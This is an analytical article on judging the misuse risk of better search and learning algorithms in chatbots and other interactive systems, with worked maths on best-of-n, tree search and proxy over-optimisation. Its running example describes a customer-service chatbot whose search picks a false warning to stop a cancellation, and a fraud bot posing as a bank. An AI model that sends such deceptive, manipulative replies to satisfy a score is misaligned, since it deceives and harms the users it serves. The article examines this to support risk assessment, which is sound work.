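# Assessing the misuse risk of better search and learning algorithms in systems that interact with people

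## Search, learning algorithms and dual use: the background

In artificial intelligence, search (also called planning) means generating candidate actions or answers, predicting or scoring their results, and choosing among them. It does not refer to web search here. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, and the language models behind chatbots and software agents now often do too. A learning algorithm is a procedure by which a model improves from data or feedback, whatever the model is for. Researchers regularly publish better versions of both, usually reporting results in mathematics, programming or games.

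Search and learning algorithms raise concerns about misuse because neither has much to do with any particular goal. A search procedure maximises a score that someone has to supply, such as the number of correct proofs or the number of subscriptions that customers fail to cancel. A better procedure can raise either number, so anyone judging whether a new algorithm is safe to publish has to consider how other people will use it, including in systems that do not exist yet.

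### The parts of search

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search in language models, divides search into a search mechanism, an estimate of reward or value, and a rule for what state follows each action. In a system that interacts with people, a policy proposes actions, a model predicts the response to each one, and an evaluator scores the predicted outcomes. The system then takes the action with the best score.

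Suppose a customer tells a telephone company's customer-service chatbot that she wants to cancel her contract. The policy, a language model, drafts three replies. Reply A confirms the cancellation. Reply B offers a cheaper tariff and explains how to cancel if she still wants to. Reply C falsely warns her that she will lose her phone number tonight if she leaves. The chatbot then runs each draft through a user simulator, a model that predicts how a person will respond. The simulator predicts a 5% chance that she stays after A, 30% after B and 50% after C. The chatbot sends C if the evaluator scores outcomes by whether she stays, and A if it scores them by whether she gets what she asked for. Only the scoring differs between the two cases; the drafts, the simulator and the rule for choosing are the same.

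Drawing several complete answers and using the one with the highest score is called best-of-n sampling; here n is three. Tree search looks further ahead by simulating the customer's answer to each reply, then the chatbot's next message, and so on, while keeping a branching record of everything it has tried. The best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, began with Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go and later became a core part of AlphaGo (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). It repeats four steps: follow a promising branch, add a new action at its end, simulate what comes after, and pass the result back up the branch so that the next round can use it. A Go program has to model an opponent's moves. Most language-model versions leave this out because mathematics problems have no opponent, but a chatbot that plans over several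 turns has to simulate the customer, since she responds to what it says.

### Search in use and search in training

A system can search during use or during training, and an assessor has to check for both. Search during use applies extra computation to the case at hand and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the change carries over to later tasks. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), a paper on planning in games, states that search alone finds strong actions from a single position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, and goes on to combine search with learning.

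Researchers were combining search and learning before today's chatbots existed. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced Expert Iteration, in which a neural network learns to imitate the choices of a tree search and then guides the next, stronger round of search. The game program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi through a loop of this kind. Developers of language models do something similar when they run a search, keep the best results and train the model to reproduce them. A 2025 survey by Wei and colleagues describes this as "internalizing" the behaviour that search has found. The model can then produce that sort of answer directly, without repeating the computationally intensive search.

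For the telephone company, this would mean training its model on the replies that won in simulation. The chatbot would then tend to write reply C without running the simulator, and so would a copy of the model used by anyone else. Checking only whether the finished product runs a search would miss this.

Current language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, rely on both search and learning. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google used reinforcement learning to encourage its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model to test several hypotheses at once, so that training shaped how the model explores in use. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, note that a score for an agent's recorded run can also serve both purposes, by supervising training or ranking candidates in best-of-n sampling. They tested the ranking on 36 tasks where some of an agent's five runs had succeeded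 and others had failed. Their verifier, which runs checks and keeps the evidence, ranked a successful run first, alone or tied, on 30 of the tasks. A simpler scoring method with the same underlying model did so on 24.

Better prediction helps too. An agent working in a company's live records cannot test plans by carrying them out, because a deletion in one trial would spoil the others. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, gave the agent a simulator that reads the real records without changing them and predicts the result of each action. On the airline part of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, success rose from 62% with one candidate plan to 86% with sixteen. With a cruder simulator built on the same language model, sixteen candidates reached only 60%, slightly below the result for one candidate with the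 better simulator. A paper that improves only the simulator can therefore matter as much as one that improves the search.

### Interactive systems and three kinds of operator

An interactive system is one whose actions change what people or other programs do next, such as a chatbot, a social media feed, a pricing program in a market or a player in a game. A theorem prover is not interactive in this sense, because a failed proof attempt does not change the theorem. When an interactive system searches, it is often predicting and steering someone's behaviour. Undesired behaviour by the system is behaviour that harms or deceives the people affected, whether or not the operator intends it, so Reply C counts as undesired even if the telephone company is pleased with it.

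Three quite different operators could end up sending messages like it.

- A malicious operator runs a chatbot that poses as a bank and scores each reply by the chance that the target transfers money.
- An operator who pursues profit at users' expense has noticed that reply C is false, has also noticed that it keeps customers, and leaves it in place. This company wishes nobody ill. It accepts the harm because other people bear it.
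- An honest operator wants satisfied customers but cannot measure satisfaction directly, so it counts the conversations that end without a cancellation. That count is a proxy objective, a measurable score that the system maximises in place of what the operator really wants. The search turns up frightening messages because frightened customers stay, and nobody at the company chose that.

The fraudster and the profit-seeking company are misusing the system, while the honest company has had an accident. In all three cases, the search found the action with the highest score, and the score rewarded something that hurts the customer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts models that fail at something people want with models that succeed at something people do not want. All three chatbots are of the second kind, so a more capable search would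 not prevent the accident and may make it worse. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, search over-exploits the evaluator's errors when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to real quality, and additional search can then lower accuracy.

The fraudster and the honest company are easy to classify under published definitions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), misuse covers cases where human intent creates the risk, even if the system works exactly as designed, whereas specification gaming (scoring well without doing what the designer meant) arises despite good intentions. The profit-seeking company is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misuse as deliberate use to cause harm, which is not this company's aim, although the report's categories overlap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) limits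 misuse to cases where a user acts against the developer's intent, but here the operator may be the developer.

It still makes more sense to count the company's conduct as misuse, because the company knows what its score does to people and could change it. By the same test, an honest operator's accident becomes misuse if the operator discovers the frightening messages and keeps the score anyway. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs intentional harm with measures such as vetting customers and disrupting malicious use, and unintentional harm with failure analysis and clearer accountability.

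### Dual use, from weapons to AI

Knowledge or technology is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace public concern about dual use to the Manhattan Project, which led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb. The earliest use of the term that Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) could find, in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, dates from 1993 and concerns weapons of mass destruction, though the writers who used it seem to have assumed that readers already knew the idea. In this early sense the two uses were civilian and military, and export control still relies on that distinction. The EU regulation quoted by Hähnel (2024) in *Conceptualizing dual use* covers items, including software, that people can use for both civil and military purposes.

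The meaning of "dual use" changed in the life sciences. In 2001 Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all vaccinated mice except some with genetic resistance, which raised the possibility of using the same method on a human poxvirus. Later that year somebody posted letters laced with anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people, of whom five died. *Dual-use decision making* dates the policy debate in biology from these events. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how, with a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, concern moved from materials and technologies to research itself, so that a published experiment could now count as dual use. The debate intensified again when scientists made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals, and it continues. In May 2025 a US executive order suspended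 federal funding for certain dangerous experiments of this type until new rules were ready, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts.

Writing on AI uses both meanings of "dual use". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described dual-use technologies as those that can serve both peaceful and military aims or, more generally, both beneficial and harmful ends. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded by a later order, brought the term "dual-use foundation model" into policy for large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) still found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability.

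Whether a manipulative chatbot counts as dual use depends on the definition. A definition that contrasts civilian and military uses would exclude it, because it is not a military item. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, concludes that this definition fits only some of the field's projects. Some definitions in biology cover only deliberate misuse, but Harris, Acton and Lin explain in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that others also include inadvertent harm from well-meant research. An assessor of interactive systems needs the broader definition, because the narrower one excludes unintended harm from chatbots run by honest operators.

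However, Grinbaum and Adomaitis observe that a definition of dual use broad enough to cover any good or bad use also covers the kitchen knife, and they suggest asking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That test seems right for algorithms too, since most of them could be misused somehow. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the dual-use label describes possible applications but gives no guidance on whether a given use is acceptable, which depends on who uses the technology, for what purpose, and on whom.

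### Why a general algorithm is a hard case

A search algorithm has no application of its own, so it cannot do harm just by escaping from a laboratory, as a dangerous virus strain can. Someone must first combine it with a policy, a way of predicting responses, a score and a supply of users. Hähnel distinguishes first-order dual use, where something can be directly misused, from higher-order dual use, where the harm comes about indirectly, and he places large language models in the higher-order group. General algorithms are even further removed from the harm, since they are among the things people use to build such models.

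Researchers disagree about whether papers on general algorithms should discuss misuse. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives authors a checklist on the effects of their work. Under its guidance, reproduced in *HISPO* (2026), they need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. Yet *HISPO* itself presents a general learning method and lists dual-use automation among the method's risks. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) goes further and mentions the possible misuse of autonomous vehicles and genetically engineered cells.

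The checklist's restraint has some merit. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) note in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that misuse is harder to identify for fundamental or abstract research, whose applications may be numerous or still unclear, and that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package. But Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harms that arise as their work circulates and others repurpose it. A paper far from any application is less likely to lead to a particular harm. Generality can increase the risk, because one improvement can reach chatbots run by fraudsters, telephone companies and honest operators, along with a great many useful systems. Neither consideration is enough to judge an algorithm safe or dangerous without looking at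 the details.

### The steps of an assessment

Risk management usually has three stages, which Righetti and Boulanin give as identifying and analysing the risks, evaluating them, and mitigating them. For a search or learning algorithm, it helps to divide the work more finely:

1. Work out what the advance changes, and how much more strongly a system that uses it would pursue whatever objective its operator supplies.
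2. Decide whether the algorithm needs a misuse assessment at all.
3. Trace how someone could misuse it in conversation, through persuasion, sales and fraud.
4. Do the same for feeds, markets and games.
5. Test for uplift before release, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the advance than with what was already available.
6. Estimate what publication adds to the risk, allowing for actors who would get the same knowledge anyway.
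7. Choose what to release, to whom and in what form.
8. Establish which institutions must review the decision and which laws apply.

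## How stronger search amplifies the objective it is given

A paper on a new search method usually reports its gain as accuracy on a benchmark, for example the share of mathematics problems solved. That figure tells an assessor little about a chatbot that maximises some other score. It is more informative to describe the advance by what an operator can now do at the same cost. Most advances change one or more of four things:

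- The number or variety of candidates. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026), in *SYMPHONY*, observe that a language model asked repeatedly for a next step tends to repeat itself. They draw steps from several different models instead, and their search then reaches correct answers after trying fewer steps. One version runs on consumer hardware.
- How far ahead the system looks, such as three exchanges with a customer instead of one.
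- The evaluator, whose scores may track the real outcome more closely.
- The simulator, which may predict people's responses more accurately.

The assessor should quantify the change where possible, as in "100 candidates with the compute previously needed for 12". Simple arithmetic then gives a first estimate of how the advance affects any score, and things the score leaves out.

### Best-of-n sampling in numbers

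Suppose that the scores of the telephone company's draft replies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the chatbot drafts n replies and sends the best one, the expected score, in standard deviations above the mean, is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draft scores below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one draft scores x and the other n − 1 score less. The result is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 2.51 for 100.

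Choosing replies by score can also change qualities that the score leaves out, such as how accurately a reply describes the customer's rights. Let r be the correlation between accuracy and the score. If the relation is linear, a reply one standard deviation above the mean in score is on average r standard deviations above the mean in accuracy, so choosing the best of n drafts changes accuracy by r × E(n) standard deviations on average. With r = −0.3 and 12 drafts, even if nobody told the system to prefer inaccurate replies, accuracy falls by an average of 0.49 standard deviations.

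| Candidates (n) | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Change in a side effect with r = −0.3 | Distance from the original model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 1.63 | −0.49 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.97 | 5.91 |

Going from 12 candidates to 100 raises the score by another 0.88 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by another 0.26. The chatbot's average reply drops from about the 31st percentile of the model's ordinary replies for accuracy to about the 23rd. A side effect that correlates positively with the score improves by the same rule, so a well-chosen score can make a chatbot more honest as well as more effective. These are first estimates, because real scores may not follow a bell curve, and a correlation that holds among ordinary replies may not hold among the extreme ones that search selects.

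The same rule gives the benefit of a better evaluator. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with what the operator wants, choosing the best of 100 candidates raises the real outcome by 1.25 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best of 12 raises it by 1.30. A paper that improves only the evaluator can therefore help an operator more than an eightfold increase in candidates.

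The last column of the table concerns how far selection moves the chatbot from the underlying model. Researchers usually measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new system and its probability under the original model, averaged over the answers the new system gives. For best-of-n sampling, the usual expression is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the model almost never draws the same answer twice. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely answers, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the expression gives 1.57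 at n = 12 and keeps growing as n increases.

A small KL divergence from the original model does not mean that the system is safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did for a comparable gain. It also notes that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. KL divergence is useful for comparing two settings of one method, but it is a poor basis for comparing a new method with an old one.

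### Tree search and the PUCT rule

Best-of-n sampling scores complete answers, but in a conversation the value of a reply depends on what the customer says next. With three possible replies at each turn and three likely reactions to each, three exchanges can produce 729 different conversations. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones by repeating four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation. During selection, the program favors replies that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Expansion adds a new reply, and evaluation scores it either on the customer's simulated response or after simulating the rest of the conversation. Backpropagation then updates the average score and number of visits for every reply on the branch.

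Programs in the AlphaZero family make the selection with a formula known as PUCT. At a position s, the program takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulations that took action a from this position. P(s,a) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action before any search. N(s) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action here, N(s,a) is the number that chose this one, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for actions that are likely under the policy but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks each time the action is tried. An older rule called UCT, described in the 2025 survey by Wei and colleagues, uses the bonus c × √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), without the policy's probabilities. For mathematics, the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues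 lists 1 to 4 as typical values of c and 16 to 128 as the typical number of simulations.

In the telephone company example, the replies are A (confirming the cancellation), B (the cheaper tariff) and C (the false warning), and the score is the chance that the customer stays. Suppose that c is 1 and that the program has run 25 simulations, so √N(s) is 5.

| Reply | P | Visits so far | Q | Bonus | Total |
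|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.60 × 5/7 = 0.429 | 0.479 |
| B | 0.30 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 5/12 = 0.125 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 × 5/9 = 0.056 | 0.556 |

The next simulation goes to C. The rule produces these visit counts if the averages stay fixed, untried replies start with an average of zero, and ties go to the likelier reply. Because the policy rarely writes C, the program does not try it until the eighteenth simulation. The next eleven simulations also go to C, and after the twenty-ninth it has more visits than either alternative. Programs of this kind commonly choose the most-visited action at the end. With a budget of 15 simulations per message, the chatbot would send the reply about the cheaper tariff, and with 30 it would send the false warning. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for each simulation could change what customers receive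 even if the company's objective, policy and simulator all stay the same.

Some search methods would be less likely to find reply C, because they discard unlikely options early. Beam search, for example, builds an answer piece by piece and keeps only the few best partial answers at each stage. This is useful for long answers. If a model makes the right choice with probability one half at each of ten steps, best-of-n sampling needs 1,024 attempts on average to produce the whole correct sequence. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of beam search that ranks partial answers by how probable the model finds them and consults an external evaluator only at the end. If the probability of the right choice at a single step is p, the number of samples ordinary beam search needs can grow with the square of 1/p. Filtering out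 rarely sampled options makes the growth nearly proportional to 1/p.

The proof assumes that, at every length, the model gives the beginning of the best answer a higher probability than any other beginning. Without that assumption, a beam search that keeps one partial answer can lose the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The search would probably discard reply C, which the model writes one time in ten, before the evaluator scored it. Two algorithms with the same gain on a mathematics benchmark can therefore differ in how readily they produce rare and harmful replies, so an assessor should check what each one uses to decide which options to discard.

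### Over-optimising a proxy

The arithmetic above assumes that the score stays equally informative however hard the system searches, which is often false when the objective is a proxy. The general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements for language models. Their evaluators were reward models, which researchers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers from GPT-3 models against the proxies and checked what happened to the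 gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

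Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways that selecting answers by a proxy score can go wrong. If the proxy is simply true quality plus random noise, selection partly favors answers that scored well by chance. True quality then improves less than the score suggests, but under ordinary conditions it does not fall. It falls when selection favors answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The experiments are several model generations old, and they do not account for any mismatch between the gold model used to measure true quality and what people want.

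Work from 2025 and 2026 has found the same effect when systems search during use, and the effect depends strongly on the evaluator. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 answers per problem from a small language model on a set of school mathematics problems and used each of four reward models to choose among them. The weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the two strongest raised it by 12% and 13%. They also proved that the possible loss grows with the number of candidates, and designed a more cautious selection method whose guarantee does not worsen as that number rises. With the weakest reward model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9% compared with no selection.

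*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough limit on how many candidates are useful in a single selection step. If one good candidate is better than its rivals by Δ, and the evaluator's scores have random errors with standard deviation σ, the limit is about 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). That is two or three candidates when Δ equals σ, eight when it is twice σ, and 91 when it is three times σ. The limit is conservative because it assumes that only one candidate is any good. The paper's experiments used beam search on 5,975 questions, with up to 16 candidates per step. When each model's own confidence served as the evaluator, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points for the other two. With an evaluator trained to judge reasoning steps, all three improved, by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Consistent with this, *Sample, Scrutinize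 and Scale* (2025) reports the largest gains when the number of candidates and the effort spent on checking them grow together.

A test with few candidates may not show what will happen with many. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search started ahead of plain repeated sampling but, in one setting, fell behind at 4 samples and trailed by about 20% at 32. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions on the method and its scores, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows in best-of-n sampling. An assessor who tests only small n therefore cannot tell a steady rise from one that will later reverse.

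However, over-optimisation does not stop a competent operator from using search well. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by how often their answers beat an answer from the original model. By that standard, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, although it still deteriorates when n is too large. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the right n requires true quality scores for a sample of answers. A fraudster can get these easily by checking whether the money arrives. The honest telephone company would have to find out whether its customers were satisfied, which it could not measure directly. So the decline at high n is mostly a problem for well-meaning operators and their users, and gives little protection against fraud.

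### What search needs in order to work on people

A system that uses search to steer someone's behaviour needs a list of possible actions, a usable simulator, a measurable score and enough time. An assessor can check whether a given application has all four, because a search method that brings large gains in mathematics may do little to help a system steer people if one is missing.

A feed ranks posts that already exist, but a chatbot has to generate its own candidate replies, and search can only choose among the replies that the policy drafts. Even if safety training has made a manipulative reply rare, drawing more samples can still produce it. If the model writes such a reply once in a hundred drafts on average, the probability of getting at least one is 11% in 12 drafts and 63% in 100. Extra sampling is unlikely to produce the reply if its probability is effectively zero, or if the drafts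 are so similar that a hundred of them offer only as much variety as five or six independent ones.

The simulator has to predict how a particular person will respond, perhaps over several turns. A theorem prover works with rules that are known exactly, but people differ, change their minds, consult their families and become suspicious when a message sounds rehearsed. Errors also build up over a long conversation, because each simulated response becomes part of the input for the next. When they do, looking further ahead is of little use and may be worse than planning one reply at a time. An operator with many users can instead try messages on real people and record what they do.

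Scores are a more troubling case because many undesired objectives suit search fairly well. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and coding, and there it often improves on a model's first answer by 10% to 40%. A computer can check whether a target has transferred money or a customer has cancelled about as reliably as it can check a sum. It is much harder to record whether a customer understood her options or will regret her decision in a year. The score fails if the outcome arrives too late or has too many other causes, which happens more often with benefits to users than with revenue.

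Whether search is fast enough depends on the medium. Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 simulations as typical for software agents. If a chatbot runs 30 simulations per message, and each needs two one-second calls to a language model, one for the customer's response and one for the score, then it takes a minute per message when it makes the calls one after another. That delay is a serious obstacle on the telephone but not by email. A developer can shorten it by running the calls in parallel, or avoid it altogether by training the model on the replies that earlier searches selected.

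### Does a poor simulator make search harmless?

Simulating people is the hardest of these conditions to meet, which is some reason to think that search in interactive systems poses little danger until simulators improve. If simulated and real responses have a correlation of only 0.1, choosing the best of 100 replies moves the real outcome by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 at a correlation of 0.5. If the simulator's errors are pure noise, unrelated to anything in the replies, the chosen replies are close to random picks from the underlying model. A fraudster would gain almost nothing from the search, and targets would be in no more danger.

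But the errors of learned simulators are usually partly systematic. Suppose the telephone company trained its simulator on transcripts in which staff were always polite. With no examples of how customers react to threats, the simulator may well predict that threatened customers stay. Search then favours threats because the simulator overestimates how well they work. Real customers might be frightened, complain to the regulator or cancel at once. The threats could harm the people who receive them even if they also lose the company business.

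Stronger search can give erratic results. Gao and colleagues used a small proxy model to score answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, and the highest-scoring of 3,000 was about a bore hole. The proxy score rose each time, but nobody could have predicted from it what the next answer would be about. If the errors came from a user simulator instead, the equally unpredictable output would be a message to a real person.

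*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, makes a related argument about automated planning in general. A plan can have side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict, and people who did not build the model themselves are less likely to notice what their stated goal leaves out. One example is a robot truck that takes the direct route to its factory and leaves a trail of oil across the path of passing animals. This is a position paper, and the experiments on over-optimisation used written questions and instructions, so extending the argument to simulated users is an inference. It seems reasonable, since the mechanism requires only an evaluator or simulator with systematic errors and a search that selects for high scores.

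Klassen and colleagues also see an opportunity in learned models, because a model detailed enough to represent side effects allows a planner to avoid them, even when the person who set the goal never thought of them. A user simulator that predicted confusion and regret as well as cancellations would let the honest company penalise plans that cause either. It would also let a fraudster act when his targets were confused. More accurate simulators therefore tend to make accidents less likely and deliberate misuse easier. Anyone who concludes that a search algorithm is low-risk because nobody can yet simulate users well should state how accurate a simulator would have to be to change that conclusion.

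## Deciding whether a general algorithm needs a misuse assessment

Most improvements to search and learning algorithms do not need a full misuse assessment, and nobody has time to do one for every paper. Assessors need a quick way to pick out the few papers that need one. The large machine-learning conferences already ask authors to screen their own papers. The best-known rule, from NeurIPS, depends on whether there is a "direct path" from the work to a harmful application. The idea is useful, but NeurIPS explains it only by example.

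### Conference rules since 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The following year it introduced a checklist, which authors must now attach to every submission. In its current guidelines, NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but it tells authors who see "a direct path to any negative applications" to point it out. For example, someone who improves the quality of generative models might mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but the developer of a generic optimisation algorithm need not mention deepfakes.

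The form that authors fill in differs slightly from these guidelines. In the copy that Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) completed for *CIG*, a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, the condition applies if "there is" a direct path, whether or not the authors see it. An author who never looked for a direct path could therefore satisfy the guidelines but not the form.

NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, technology that gives incorrect results, and misuse. These roughly match the profit-seeking telephone company, the honest one and the fraudster, so an author who considers only criminals misses two of the three. Authors answer the checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a". NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but generally not for answering "no" or "n/a".

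The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required a separate impact statement in 2026. If a paper's consequences were the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, its authors could copy ICML's statement that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to think before using this statement, because ethics reviewers would see it if anyone flagged the paper. Those reviewers can only comment, but the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. ICML referred authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for advice on writing an impact statement, and it holds them responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where the act applies.

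ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, recommends but does not require an ethics statement in its 2027 rules. Authors must read and acknowledge its code of ethics, and those whose work raises questions under the code may add a statement of up to a page. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which could cover a planning algorithm. Authors who know of no ethical issue can leave the statement out instead of adding a stock sentence. ACL Rolling Review, a review service for language-processing research, encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path" to applications, and does not require the path to be direct.

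The same tree search paper could therefore include an "n/a" with a short explanation at NeurIPS, the stock statement at ICML, and nothing at ICLR. An assessor should not treat any of these as evidence that the algorithm is safe. Authors are unlikely to be penalized for writing more. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS told reviewers to reward authors who are open about negative effects on society.

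### Does generality excuse an algorithm?

The deepfake example reflects the reasonable view that authors have nothing useful to say when there is no direct path to harm. A researcher who has made an optimiser faster knows about optimisers and probably very little about fraud. Anything she wrote about scams would apply equally to every other optimiser and to faster computer chips. Her method may also help people detect fraud as much as it helps them commit it. Readers who see the same paragraph in hundreds of papers will start to skip it, even where it matters.

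But without guessing what criminals might do, she can report facts about her method that would be hard for an assessor to find elsewhere. She knows whether it reaches the same score with a third of the simulations, and whether it discards actions that the policy rarely proposes. The second property could determine whether the telephone company's chatbot ever finds the false warning.

More generally, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that anyone who demands a direct link between a piece of research and a failure will overlook indirect causes, feedback loops and contributing factors. They were defending safety research with indirect benefits, but the argument applies equally to research with indirect harms. A path to harm can also become more direct without any change to the algorithm. When tree search was mainly a way to play Go, a faster version did not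 help con artists, but it does now that people have built chatbots that plan with tree search.

One could even treat generality as the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where exposure is how much people come into contact with the hazard. A general algorithm can increase exposure because many systems can adopt it. Suppose 20 operators adopt a tool made for telephone fraud and half misuse it, while 10,000 adopt a general search library and 1% misuse it. The library then has 100 misusers, compared with 10 for the fraud tool.

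Hendrycks and Mazeika count reasoning and sequential decision-making among a model's general capabilities. If a method intended to improve safety also raises these capabilities, they call the side effect a "capabilities externality". They recommend that safety researchers measure it, for example by checking whether the method improves scores on Atari games or image classification. For a paper on planning, higher general capability is the main result, so it would be odd to scrutinize that paper less than a safety paper that increases it as a side effect.

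However, this argument covers most of machine learning, and a rule that sends every general improvement for a full assessment does not help anyone choose between them. The search library also has 9,900 adopters who do not misuse it. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the overall effect of capability on safety as mixed. A system that plans over a longer period can achieve harder goals, but it may also act more prudently and avoid irreversible steps. Once somebody has found a path to harm, generality is a reason to take it seriously because many operators could follow it, but generality is not evidence that such a path exists.

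There is also a good case for assessing finished systems instead of algorithms. In the telephone company example, the harm came from the score, which is not part of the search procedure. The company knows what it is maximising, who its customers are and what they complain about, and it can change the score. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard safety as a property of a whole system of people and technology, in which monitoring, competition and staff attitudes all matter. A paper on tree search doesn't describe these conditions, or the score and customers of a company that might use the method.

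This approach depends on someone being willing to assess the finished system. A fraudster will not do it, and a company that profits from the false warning has little reason to look for it. Once the system is finished, the researchers cannot take the algorithm back. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, so it may not apply to AI, but search algorithms do involve early decisions of this kind. A company that downloads a search method also takes on its rule for discarding unlikely actions, perhaps without knowing the rule exists.

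Researchers and operators should divide the work. Researchers should always report what their method changes, since they already know this and can explain it in a few sentences. Operators should assess their scores and their users. A full misuse assessment before publication is worth the effort when only a few ordinary steps separate the algorithm from an undesired use.

### What authors write

Joseph and colleagues' exploration method rewards an agent for trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Several models predict the next outcome, and the reward is larger when their predictions disagree, after subtracting what the agent would already have learned from earlier steps of the same plan. The researchers tested the method on twelve tasks in grid mazes and simulated physical environments. They answered "N/A" on broader impacts, explaining that the work is foundational and that they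 foresee no direct path to particular consequences beyond those of general advances in reinforcement learning.

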